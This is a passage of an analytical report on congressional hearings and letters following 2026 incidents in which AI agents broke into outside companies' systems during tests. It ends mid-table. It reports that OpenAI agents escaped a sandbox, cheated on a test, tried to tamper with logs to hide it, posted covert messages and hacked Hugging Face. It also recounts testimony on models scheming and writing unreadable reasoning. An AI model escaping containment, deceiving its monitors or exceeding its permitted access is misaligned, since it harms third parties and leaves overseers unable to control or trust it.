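# Congressional hearings on AI safety incidents: what they can and cannot achieve

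## What an oversight hearing is and how to judge one

A congressional hearing is a meeting at which a committee of the United States House of Representatives or Senate takes testimony from witnesses. Committees hold hearings to prepare bills, check on federal agencies, vet the president's nominees and investigate scandals and accidents in government and private companies. Recently, they have also held hearings on failures of artificial intelligence (AI). On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without permission. The subcommittee's chairman said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained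 AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Altman broke no law by declining, because a committee's invitation has no legal force. Committees get much of their information through such requests.

### Committees and the people who run them

Each chamber has about two dozen standing and select committees, according to *Defining Congressional Oversight and Measuring Its Effectiveness* (Levin and Bean, 2021), an overview by a former senator and his longtime investigator. House and Senate rules define each committee's jurisdiction only in broad subject terms. Several committees can therefore claim the same event, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) explains. An AI break-in might go to a commerce committee as a consumer matter or to a judiciary committee as a question of liability. The September hearing took place under the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and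 Governmental Affairs, which has one of the broadest jurisdictions in Congress.

The chair, who comes from the majority party, controls the agenda and has wide discretion over how a hearing runs. The ranking member, the senior member from the other party, can propose and object but cannot convene a hearing. House rules do let the minority claim one extra day of hearings on the same subject for its own witnesses, according to the archived page *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*. Ordinary members cannot call hearings or issue subpoenas (binding orders to testify or hand over documents). In August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because they were in the minority, they could only request hearings, not convene them.

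### Types of hearing

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts hearings into four kinds. A legislative hearing gathers information for a bill that may not have been written yet. An oversight hearing reviews how the executive branch carries out policy. An investigative hearing examines alleged wrongdoing by officials, or private conduct that may call for a new law. Its witnesses are more likely to appear under subpoena and under oath. A confirmation hearing considers the president's nominees and has little to do with AI companies.

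Under that scheme, a session about a company's conduct is investigative. The Lugar Center's *Category Descriptions*, written for an index of committee activity, by contrast has a category for "private sector oversight", and its examples include the hearings on the energy company Enron and on the tobacco industry. This wider usage fits AI better. Under it, an oversight hearing is any committee session that examines how a body or company has behaved, rather than the text of a bill.

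In practice the types overlap. At the September hearing, the chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, moved from the break-in to whether developers should pay for damage their systems cause, a question about a future statute. When the company at issue doesn't attend, a hearing becomes more like what the Lugar Center calls fact finding, where outside experts describe a general problem.

### From the incident to the report

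Levin and Bean describe an inquiry that begins with staff reading what government auditors and researchers have already written, asking for briefings, sending letters, collecting documents and interviewing people. In the podcast interview *Why Is Congressional Oversight Important, and How Can It Be Done Well?*, Bean put the hearing "sort of at the end of the process", after staff have established the facts and written them up.

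After an AI incident, the first public step is usually a letter with questions and a deadline. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Hawley's inquiry opened with 16 questions to Altman. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate queries. A company may answer in full, in part or not at all, and it may also send people to brief committee staff in private. The Congressional Research Service describes such informal contacts as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. Many inquiries end at this stage because the members have learned what they wanted to know.

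If the chair wants a hearing, the committee invites witnesses, and it may subpoena those who refuse. Some committees can also take depositions, in which staff lawyers question a witness under oath and in private. Depositions suit complicated subjects because staff can find out before the hearing who knows the facts.

House witnesses usually file written testimony 24 to 48 hours before a hearing and then summarise it aloud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). Most House committees rarely require an oath, though oaths are more common at investigative hearings. Even without an oath, lying to Congress is a federal crime. Witnesses may refuse to give self-incriminating answers, but unlike defendants in court, they have no right to cross-examine others or present evidence.

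Each member then usually gets five minutes to question the whole panel, although the House rule allows five minutes per witness. With four witnesses, that leaves 75 seconds for each, including answers, which is very little time to find out why a company's monitoring missed something. House rules also let committees set aside up to an hour, split equally between the parties, for longer questioning by selected members or professional staff.

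The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* notes that staff may draft further questions for the witnesses after a hearing. Answers to these "questions for the record" can include technical detail that would not fit into 75 seconds, and the committee may print them with the transcript. Follow-up can matter more than the hearing itself. During the Watergate inquiry, White House adviser John Dean testified that President Nixon might have had a taping system. Committee staff pursued the remark, and another official confirmed that the system existed.

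The process may end in a report, a bill, or neither. Every step after the incident is optional, and committees can take the steps out of order. Investigations take months and often more than a year, according to the *Congressional Oversight Investigations Primer* from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Hawley's subcommittee met about three weeks after news of his 16 questions, so its hearing came near the start of the fact-finding, at least on the public timeline.

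### How a hearing differs from a law, a lawsuit and a briefing

Hearings, statutes and court cases differ in whom they bind and in what happens to someone who disobeys, but people often treat them as interchangeable ways of "holding a company accountable."

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows from disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing by invitation | Nobody | Bad publicity, perhaps a subpoena |
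| Hearing under subpoena | The recipient of the subpoena | Possible contempt proceedings |
| Closed staff briefing | Nobody, though lying is still a crime | Nothing directly; the committee may escalate |
| Agency investigation | The company under investigation, within existing law | A court can enforce the agency's demands; a proven violation can bring penalties or orders |
| Lawsuit | The parties | The court can enforce its judgment, and punish breach of an injunction as contempt of court |
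| Statute | Everyone within its terms | The penalties it lays down |

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, does much more than a hearing can. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Civil penalties back these duties, which apply at all times, whether or not a committee chair takes an interest.

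A lawsuit is narrower than a hearing, but it can end in a court order. The day before the September hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in. Liu reports that the group wants an injunction barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. No committee could issue such an injunction. The Supreme Court held in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress is neither a law enforcement nor a trial agency, so a committee can expose a breach of the law but cannot punish it.

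### What counts as an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, proposes two terms in *Name it to tame it*. An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not.

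Separating incidents that cause harm from near misses is awkward when studying Congress, because members react to both. It is more useful to define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside the limits its developer set and so could have caused harm. A lab safety failure is an AI incident traceable to the developer's own testing, safeguards, monitoring or decisions. Three cases show where these definitions work well and where they are harder to apply.

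Suppose a model breaks into an outside company's system during a test. This is an AI incident even if nothing is damaged, provided the model exceeded its limits. If the developer set those limits carelessly, so that the model arguably followed its instructions, then whether it is an incident depends on the harm of the intrusion itself. It is almost certainly also a lab safety failure, since the developer designed and ran the test. Yet it may not count under SB 53. Three of that law's four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, legislators narrowed some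 categories to events that actually result in harm. A developer might therefore not have to report an event to the state even if it alarms many senators.

Cases where a criminal misuses a working model are harder to classify, because the model does what the user asks. Under the OECD's wording, this is still an incident if the use leads to harm. Under the definition used here, it depends on whether the model contributed enough to count as a cause. SB 53 offers a sensible guide. It excludes information that anyone could get in much the same form elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Whether the incident is also a lab safety failure depends on what the developer did, including whether its safeguards failed or its staff saw warnings and let the account keep running. The company holds most of the evidence on this.

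When a chatbot harms a user, say by encouraging self-harm, the injury makes the case an AI incident, although cause and effect can be hard to establish for one person. The model may have stayed within the limits its developer set. The case is also a lab safety failure if those limits were bad, for instance because the company skipped a test or released the product despite poor test results.

In the last two cases, then, nobody can tell whether the incident was a lab safety failure until someone has examined what happened inside the company. A committee that calls it one at the start of a hearing is drawing its conclusion before it has the evidence.

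### Three tests of effective oversight

Levin and Bean found little research on how to measure the effectiveness of oversight and no consensus on the best measure. They suggest judging an investigation by its quality, bipartisanship, credibility and effect on policy. Bipartisanship and credibility are better understood as means to an end. Levin and Bean acknowledge that an inquiry without visible policy impact might have "limited utility even if well-done, bipartisan, and credible".

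For AI companies, three tests of results are more practical: whether the hearing brought out new information, whether the company changed its conduct, and whether the hearing led to a binding rule or to enforcement. The information must be new to the public or to Congress, so repeating a company's published blog post does not count. The second and third tests are separate because a company can quietly drop a voluntary change but not a legal duty, although Levin and Bean would group both under policy impact. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) leans toward the third test, urging the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation.

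A hearing can pass one test and fail the others because different people control each result. Witnesses hold the facts, managers decide what the company does, and a federal statute normally needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. A committee might obtain a damning document but lack the votes to pass a bill. Or it might learn nothing, but a company might add a safeguard to avoid another embarrassing televised hearing.

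How a hearing scores also depends on when one judges it. According to POGO, a Senate committee began investigating sudden price rises for older drugs in 2015 and reported in 2016, and a resulting bill became law in 2017. The investigation would have failed the third test in 2016. The AI hearings of autumn 2026 are too recent to judge conclusively on that test.

It is also hard to tell whether a hearing caused a later change. Letters, press coverage, a lawsuit and a hearing all followed the Hugging Face break-in within about ten weeks, and any of them could explain a later change at OpenAI. Some effects are indirect. Brian Feinstein, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that regulators may take a hearing as a signal of Congress's priorities and act on it themselves. Feinstein counts around 300 oversight hearings a year and finds that they can be very effective under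 the right conditions, but that research mainly concerns federal agencies, which depend on Congress for their money and powers. AI developers mostly do not, so the finding may not apply to them.

A hearing can pass a test and still not have been worth holding. The Congressional Research Service lists members' and staff's time as scarce resources and notes that an inquiry sometimes needs only a telephone call. If a call would have produced the same fact, the hearing added only publicity. POGO warns that one-sided investigations waste public money, draw attention away from real oversight and can damage people and institutions unnecessarily. But Levin and Bean would also count a failure to investigate, where Congress should have done so, as ineffective oversight, though they concede that such failures are difficult to measure.

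## The 2026 AI agent intrusions and the hearings that followed

### The break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and software. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and they escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (IST, 2026), an analysis from a security think tank. OpenAI apparently did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Its security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on OpenAI's own account.

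Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a separate set of intrusions at the end of July. Its agents had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026). By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Its review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that the models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the targets were real, but found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. IST also lists an incident in which a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during a test that the British government's AI Security Institute had permitted.

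Reports of intrusions by models from two more frontier developers followed. In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed an intrusion by one of its models (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported three intrusions by Google's model (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

Only OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, although some news reports merge these events and say Anthropic's models took part. An investigator would need to keep the cases separate because they raise different questions. OpenAI's agents worked together in large numbers and tried to hide their activity, so a committee would want to know what the company's monitoring detected and how staff responded. It would ask Anthropic how a test came to be connected to the internet and why the company took months to notice.

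### The letters of 10 August

In his first reported contact with Congress after the breach, Altman was due to meet privately in late July with Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). On 31 July, Public Citizen asked Congress to start an investigation immediately in an open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

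House Democrats sent three letters on 10 August. In a letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies, who "should answer questions under oath". Nineteen members signed it. They wanted testimony on what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They also raised AI's threat to jobs, so a hearing on their terms could have covered much more than the break-ins.

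The other two letters went to the companies. Twenty-nine members, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, asked OpenAI how it monitors agents during tests and whether the agents had evaded its safety controls. They cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests. Twenty-two members asked Anthropic which safety measures it had introduced since its own incidents. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two letters together contained 23 numbered questions and set a deadline of 24 August, although its headline assigns all 23 to OpenAI. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help a later model escape its constraints.

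These questions were more specific than anything in the letter to the Speaker, but the signers belonged to the minority and could not compel an answer. Johnson, a Republican, favoured a light-touch framework for AI, and had met Altman in June and spoken well of it afterwards. Three days before the letters went out, President Trump had complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

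Neither company appears to have answered the August letters publicly, though either may have replied privately or briefed staff. Two days after the deadline, OpenAI published a long report on the incident. It contained some of what the members had asked for, but it was not a reply to them, and OpenAI chose what to include.

### What the public knew by the end of August

OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day, 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR is a nonprofit external evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety work).

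According to Redwood Research's figures from the joint investigation, OpenAI began experiments on 8 July that launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 attacked Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that earlier accounts had described only one or two agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) repeated the figures on 29 August and described how the agents had divided the work among themselves.

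Greenblatt (2026), one of the Redwood researchers, explained in a summary of 27 August that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the cheating past the scoring system, including by trying to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of that effort.

The House members' letter to the Speaker described a model that went undetected "for days", but OpenAI's own report implies that about two months passed between the first sign of trouble and the discovery of the breach. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, and did not understand what this implied. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests in July, and the agents soon had the message board running again.

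OpenAI gave the outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done, and Redwood Research calls the exercise an excellent precedent. But OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, which Greenblatt gives as 7 to 13 July. The public record was therefore detailed on one week of agent behaviour but much thinner on what OpenAI's staff knew and decided in the two months before it. A congressional inquiry had the most to add on those earlier decisions.

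### The September letters

Senator Josh Hawley sought that material in a letter to Altman. Hawley is a member of the Republican majority, and his subcommittee deals with disaster management. The letter, dated 9 September according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, put 16 questions to OpenAI, with answers due on 1 October. Hawley also asked for internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

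His case against the company rested mostly on OpenAI's own report. He called it "reckless" to keep testing after staff had seen agents misbehave. He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, and that the outside investigators had seen too little of the events before and after the attack. The letter also cited researchers at Anthropic who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

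Two Democratic senators wrote to OpenAI in the same week. Blumenthal (2026) asked for answers by 24 September. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and asked for a list of them all. He also asked how OpenAI had overlooked nearly 20,000 covert messages its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks, and whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. ABC News reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing OpenAI's models.

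OpenAI responded to the senators through the press. A spokesperson called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and pointed to the "detailed report" that the company had already published. This did little to answer Hawley, who had complained about what the report left out. Neither OpenAI nor the senators appear to have published fuller answers since.

The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports plans for a private, hour-long bipartisan session for senators on 16 September. One of the three speakers was to be Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on METR's investigation, so senators who attended could question an investigator two weeks before the public hearing.

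### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers to his 16 questions were due. Members therefore questioned witnesses without the documents Hawley had requested, unless OpenAI had sent them early.

Five witnesses took the oath:

- Chris Painter, president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, another external evaluator
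- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, which protects industrial control systems
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group

None of them worked for a frontier developer. Altman had declined Hawley's invitation, which OpenAI said it received only on the Friday before the hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). That left two full working days to prepare him for sworn testimony about an incident over which the company faced an investigation and, as it turned out, a lawsuit. The short notice is a fair reason for missing that date, but it wouldn't excuse refusing a later one. OpenAI also said it had held dozens of meetings in recent weeks with members of both parties in both chambers, though what it told them is not public.

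Of the witnesses, Painter had the most direct knowledge of the facts. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during a cybersecurity evaluation, that roughly 1,200 had joined the message board and that about 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face. He could speak with authority about the agents' behaviour because OpenAI had given METR the data, but he was less able to explain why OpenAI's managers had resumed testing in July.

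Hobbhahn spoke about AI systems in general, saying that researchers already see "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing some other goal, and that models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. He wanted independent evaluators involved throughout a model's development, and developers to keep models' written reasoning readable to people. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be until AI systems communicated in ways that people could not reliably read. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had found reasoning that was only partly in English and that people could not fully follow. Hobbhahn knew of no reliable technical fix.

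Kokotajlo described a future in which companies put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less and less direct human supervision. Gaudette turned to present-day attacks, saying that AI had not so far produced new ways to attack industrial systems but had made attacks faster and easier. His example was an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system steered a human attacker towards the equipment that runs the plant. The attempt failed because the utility had taken a basic security precaution. He added that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly.

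#### The argument over liability

Hawley argued that an AI agent is a product, and that a company that makes a product recklessly should be liable for the damage. He summarized this as "If you break it, you pay for it." *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) also reports his call for product-liability standards. By the next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

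Ohm agreed that developers should be liable. For physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, he went further and urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable care. He said developers can already be held liable under existing law, such as state negligence and product-liability law and federal and state rules against unfair or deceptive practices, but he expected years of confusing case law if Congress left the matter there. Criminal hacking laws are a poor fit because they usually require proof of human intent, and in these incidents nobody may have intended a break-in.

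Under Hawley's recklessness standard, a plaintiff would need evidence of what the company knew. In the Hugging Face case, that would mean finding out what OpenAI's staff made of the warning signs in May and why they started testing again. Under Ohm's strict liability standard, a plaintiff would need to show only that the agents caused the damage. A senator who favours a recklessness standard therefore has a particular reason to want OpenAI's internal records.

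The Democrats put more weight on rules that would apply before anything goes wrong. Andy Kim, the ranking member, said voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough, a day after AI executives had signed one at the White House. He also worried that nobody knows how many incidents happen, because companies may never report most of them. Richard Blumenthal promoted a separate bill for federal testing of advanced models. Ashley Moody, a Republican, also asked about incident reporting and transparency.

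#### The argument over China

Most Republicans on the subcommittee were closer to Trump than to Hawley. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Ernst said. Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared some of that concern and said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place".

Their argument depends on the assumptions that safeguards would slow American companies, that China would not impose similar ones, and that China would gain a dangerous lead as a result. Gallego disputed the assumption about China, saying that a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would hardly let rogue agents operate freely in its own economy. That is plausible for domestic control, but a government could strictly control agents at home and still develop more capable ones as fast as it can. The assumption about American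 companies also needs more support when the proposal is liability. A law on who pays for a break-in would not itself halt development, although a company afraid of large damages might choose to test more slowly.

### Checking the testimony against the earlier record

The September hearing is a good test of whether a committee can bring out anything new, because the two long reports had come out five weeks earlier. The table lists the main factual claims reported from the hearing and shows whether each was already public.

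| Claim at the hearing | Witness | Earlier publication | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents | Painter | Redwood Research, 26 August, gives "tens of thousands" | A different figure for a known fact |
| About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | Painter | Redwood Research, 26 August; Axios, 29 August | No |
| About 700 agents took part in the breach | Painter | Redwood Research, 26 August; Washington Examiner, 27 August | No |
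| Agents cheated on the test and spent days hiding it | Painter | Greenblatt, 27 August | No |
| The breach was an offshoot of a larger effort | Painter | Greenblatt, 27 August, also using the word "offshoot" | No |
| Models knowingly deceive people in pursuit of other goals | Hobbhahn | Existing research, by his own description | No |
| People could not fully follow one OpenAI model's reasoning | Hobbhahn | A finding from 2025, by his own account | Probably not |
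| An AI system guided an attack on a Mexican water utility | Gaudette | Uncertain; Dragos or others may have described it before | Uncertain |

Four of Painter's five claims had already been published, and newspapers had reported the most striking numbers. This is unsurprising, because he was presenting the findings of an investigation his own organisation had published.

The exception is the number of agents launched. Liu reports the figure from the testimony as "about 10,000", well below "tens of thousands". Painter may have been counting only some of the experiments, since Redwood's figure covers several different models. The difference doesn't change the main finding, but it does change the share of agents that joined the message board. That share is about 12% if OpenAI launched 10,000 agents, and 4% if it launched, say, 30,000. Anyone estimating how often agents join in this kind of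 behaviour would need to know which total to use, and a question for the record could have settled that.

Gaudette's example is the most likely to have been new information, but it concerned a criminal using AI against a utility and revealed nothing about how a frontier developer had handled its tests. Hobbhahn said that leading developers could build fully automated AI researchers within two years, and Kokotajlo described where that might lead. Senators may find these forecasts useful, but nobody can check them against a record yet.

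The testimony was probably new to some members of Congress, if not to the public. Senators have little time to read a 91-page technical report, and the hearing let them ask Painter, who represented its authors, what it meant. It also put the findings into sworn testimony. But the members who took the lead on the subject had the least to learn from Painter's figures. Hawley had already drawn on OpenAI's report in his letter, Blumenthal's questions show that he knew the case well, and Sanders had arranged a briefing with one of the investigators.

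OpenAI held most of the information the public still lacked on 29 September, including why it had resumed testing, what it had removed from its report and how many similar incidents it had seen. Press reports of the hearing contain no answers to these questions, and no witness could speak for the company. On the evidence available, the hearing added little to public knowledge of the breach. It revealed more about senators' positions on liability and China.

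More information about OpenAI's safeguards came three weeks later from outside Congress. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tried to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents. They found several previously unknown weaknesses. Like the August investigation, such work depends on the company's willingness to give testers access.

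### The House hearings in December

The House took up the subject on 2 December, after the midterm elections. *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (House Oversight Committee, 2026) lists two Oversight subcommittees for the session, one for cybersecurity and one for economic growth and regulation. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the developers whose models had broken into outside systems. The subcommittees heard from technology and cybersecurity experts, according to reporter Derek Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026).

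Democrats promised to start investigating AI companies in January and to push for new rules. Maxwell Frost argued that a company that builds a model capable of such breaches must also secure the systems it runs the model on, and can't blame an uncontrollable model for gaps in its own defences. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Congress to require companies to test models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to regulators, and give independent evaluators access.

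Republicans first wanted to know where existing law falls short. Eric Burlison pointed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and to the laws on fraud and theft. He also doubted that a regulation that takes two or three years to write could suit a technology that would look entirely different by then. The hacking statute, however, requires intent, and in many of these cases no person had asked for a break-in, a problem Ohm had described in September. Burlison's objection about speed applies more to detailed technical rules than to a duty to report incidents, which need not depend on how a particular model works.

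Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, agreed with the Republicans about using existing law but held the developers responsible. He said the incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people had designed the test environments, set the goals and supervised the runs. On this view, "rogue AI" is a misleading label for a failure of ordinary care. OpenAI's account of May and July fits this view fairly well, because staff saw a warning sign, misjudged it and carried on. Yet the agents also organised themselves and hid what they were doing without being asked to, and ordinary care may not be enough to prevent that. Frost and Chilson disagree about new laws, but both would have an investigation focus on what the companies' staff did.

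The Democrats' promise depends on who controls the House. Derek Johnson's report implies, without giving the election result, that Democrats will be in the majority when the new Congress meets in January. If so, they will choose the committee chairs, who can schedule the hearings that Casar and his colleagues could only request in August. Those chairs could also threaten to subpoena a chief executive who declined an invitation, which Hawley did not publicly do in September.

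As of 6 December, one more hearing is scheduled before then. On 10 December a House Homeland Security subcommittee plans to discuss frontier AI, encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists as witnesses the chief executive of Dragos, a policy officer from the company Armadin, the head of an industrial cybersecurity coalition and a researcher from the AI Now Institute. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta is on the list.

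## Why Congress holds hearings before, or instead of, passing laws

By 6 December 2026, committees in both chambers had held hearings on the AI break-ins, and Congress had passed no law in response. Much of the reason is procedural. A committee chair can decide alone to hold a hearing, but passing a law requires the agreement of hundreds of people, several of whom can block it on their own.

### The steps to a hearing and to a statute

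A committee chair can hold a hearing without a vote of either chamber, by choosing a subject and a date and inviting witnesses. House and Senate rules normally require a week's public notice, but a committee can shorten that for good cause, so a hearing can follow an incident within days. Hawley's September hearing put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, as Roll Call noted, but they had no formal way to stop it. A witness who stays away, as Altman did, can weaken a hearing but can't prevent it.

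A bill can fail at about eleven points:

| Stage | Who can stop the bill there |
|---|---|
| 1. Committee agenda in the first chamber | The chair, by never scheduling a vote |
| 2. Committee vote | A majority of the committee |
| 3. Floor agenda | The chamber's majority leadership |
| 4. Floor vote | A majority of the chamber |
| 5–8. The same four stages in the second chamber | The same people there |
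| 9. Ending debate in the Senate | Usually any 41 senators, since it takes 60 votes |
| 10. Agreeing on a single text | Either chamber |
| 11. Signature | The president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override the veto |

The count is rough, since leaders can bypass a committee or attach a proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill. But most bills die at the first stage without anyone voting against them. Every unfinished bill also lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors must then start again.

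In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess. That was enough to delay every House AI bill until after the election.

AI bills can advance when the subject is narrower. On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill to protect children from harmful chatbots, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2026). Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote. But the vote took the bill past only the second of the eleven stages.

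### Fire alarms and police patrols

The ease of holding a hearing doesn't explain why members so often wait for an accident first. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered an answer in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). Other scholars had complained that Congress neglected its duty to oversee federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress preferred one form of oversight to another.

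In police-patrol oversight, a committee on its own initiative inspects a sample of an agency's work for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

McCubbins and Schwartz assume that legislators want credit from potential supporters. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time examining conduct that bothers nobody, and because they only check a sample, they can miss violations that voters care about. With an alarm, the complaint comes from someone who already cares, so the legislator gets credit for responding while other people do most of the monitoring. McCubbins and Schwartz thought this could also improve oversight, because Congress often writes vague goals into law and complaints help clarify what violates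 them.

The timing of events in 2026 fits the theory well. No committee was inspecting OpenAI's tests in May, when its staff saw the first warning sign, but members of both parties sent letters after the public disclosures in July and August. The theory fits AI developers less well, because McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about agencies that carry out Congress's instructions. A frontier developer has few such instructions to violate, so members can call its conduct reckless but often can't point to a federal rule it broke.

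Developers also largely control whether Congress learns of an incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, but OpenAI had to identify the agents responsible. Anthropic found its first three cases, which dated back to April, by reviewing its past tests after OpenAI's disclosure, according to an op-ed on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). If Anthropic had kept quiet, Congress might never have heard about them. Employees can raise concerns too. Solender reports that several bipartisan efforts appeared within about a week of current and former OpenAI and Anthropic staff speaking publicly about the dangers of their products.

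If every disclosure brings hostile letters and a televised hearing, a company has a reason to disclose less. There is little sign of that so far. Anthropic, for example, disclosed a fourth case in September, after House Democrats had already written to it. However, the public would not know about incidents that a company kept to itself.

A law could make the alarm less dependent on the company's goodwill. Lieu's office describes a bill by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have to notify Congress of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. California, New York and Illinois already have reporting rules, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In McCubbins and Schwartz's account,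 Congress builds an alarm system and then waits for it to ring, but it has mostly not built one for AI.

### The federal bills of 2026

Moran's bill is one of many. The table lists the latest reported status of the main proposals, none of which appears to have reached a committee vote.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Order federal standards for deploying AI agents securely | House bill, announced after the Hugging Face breach |
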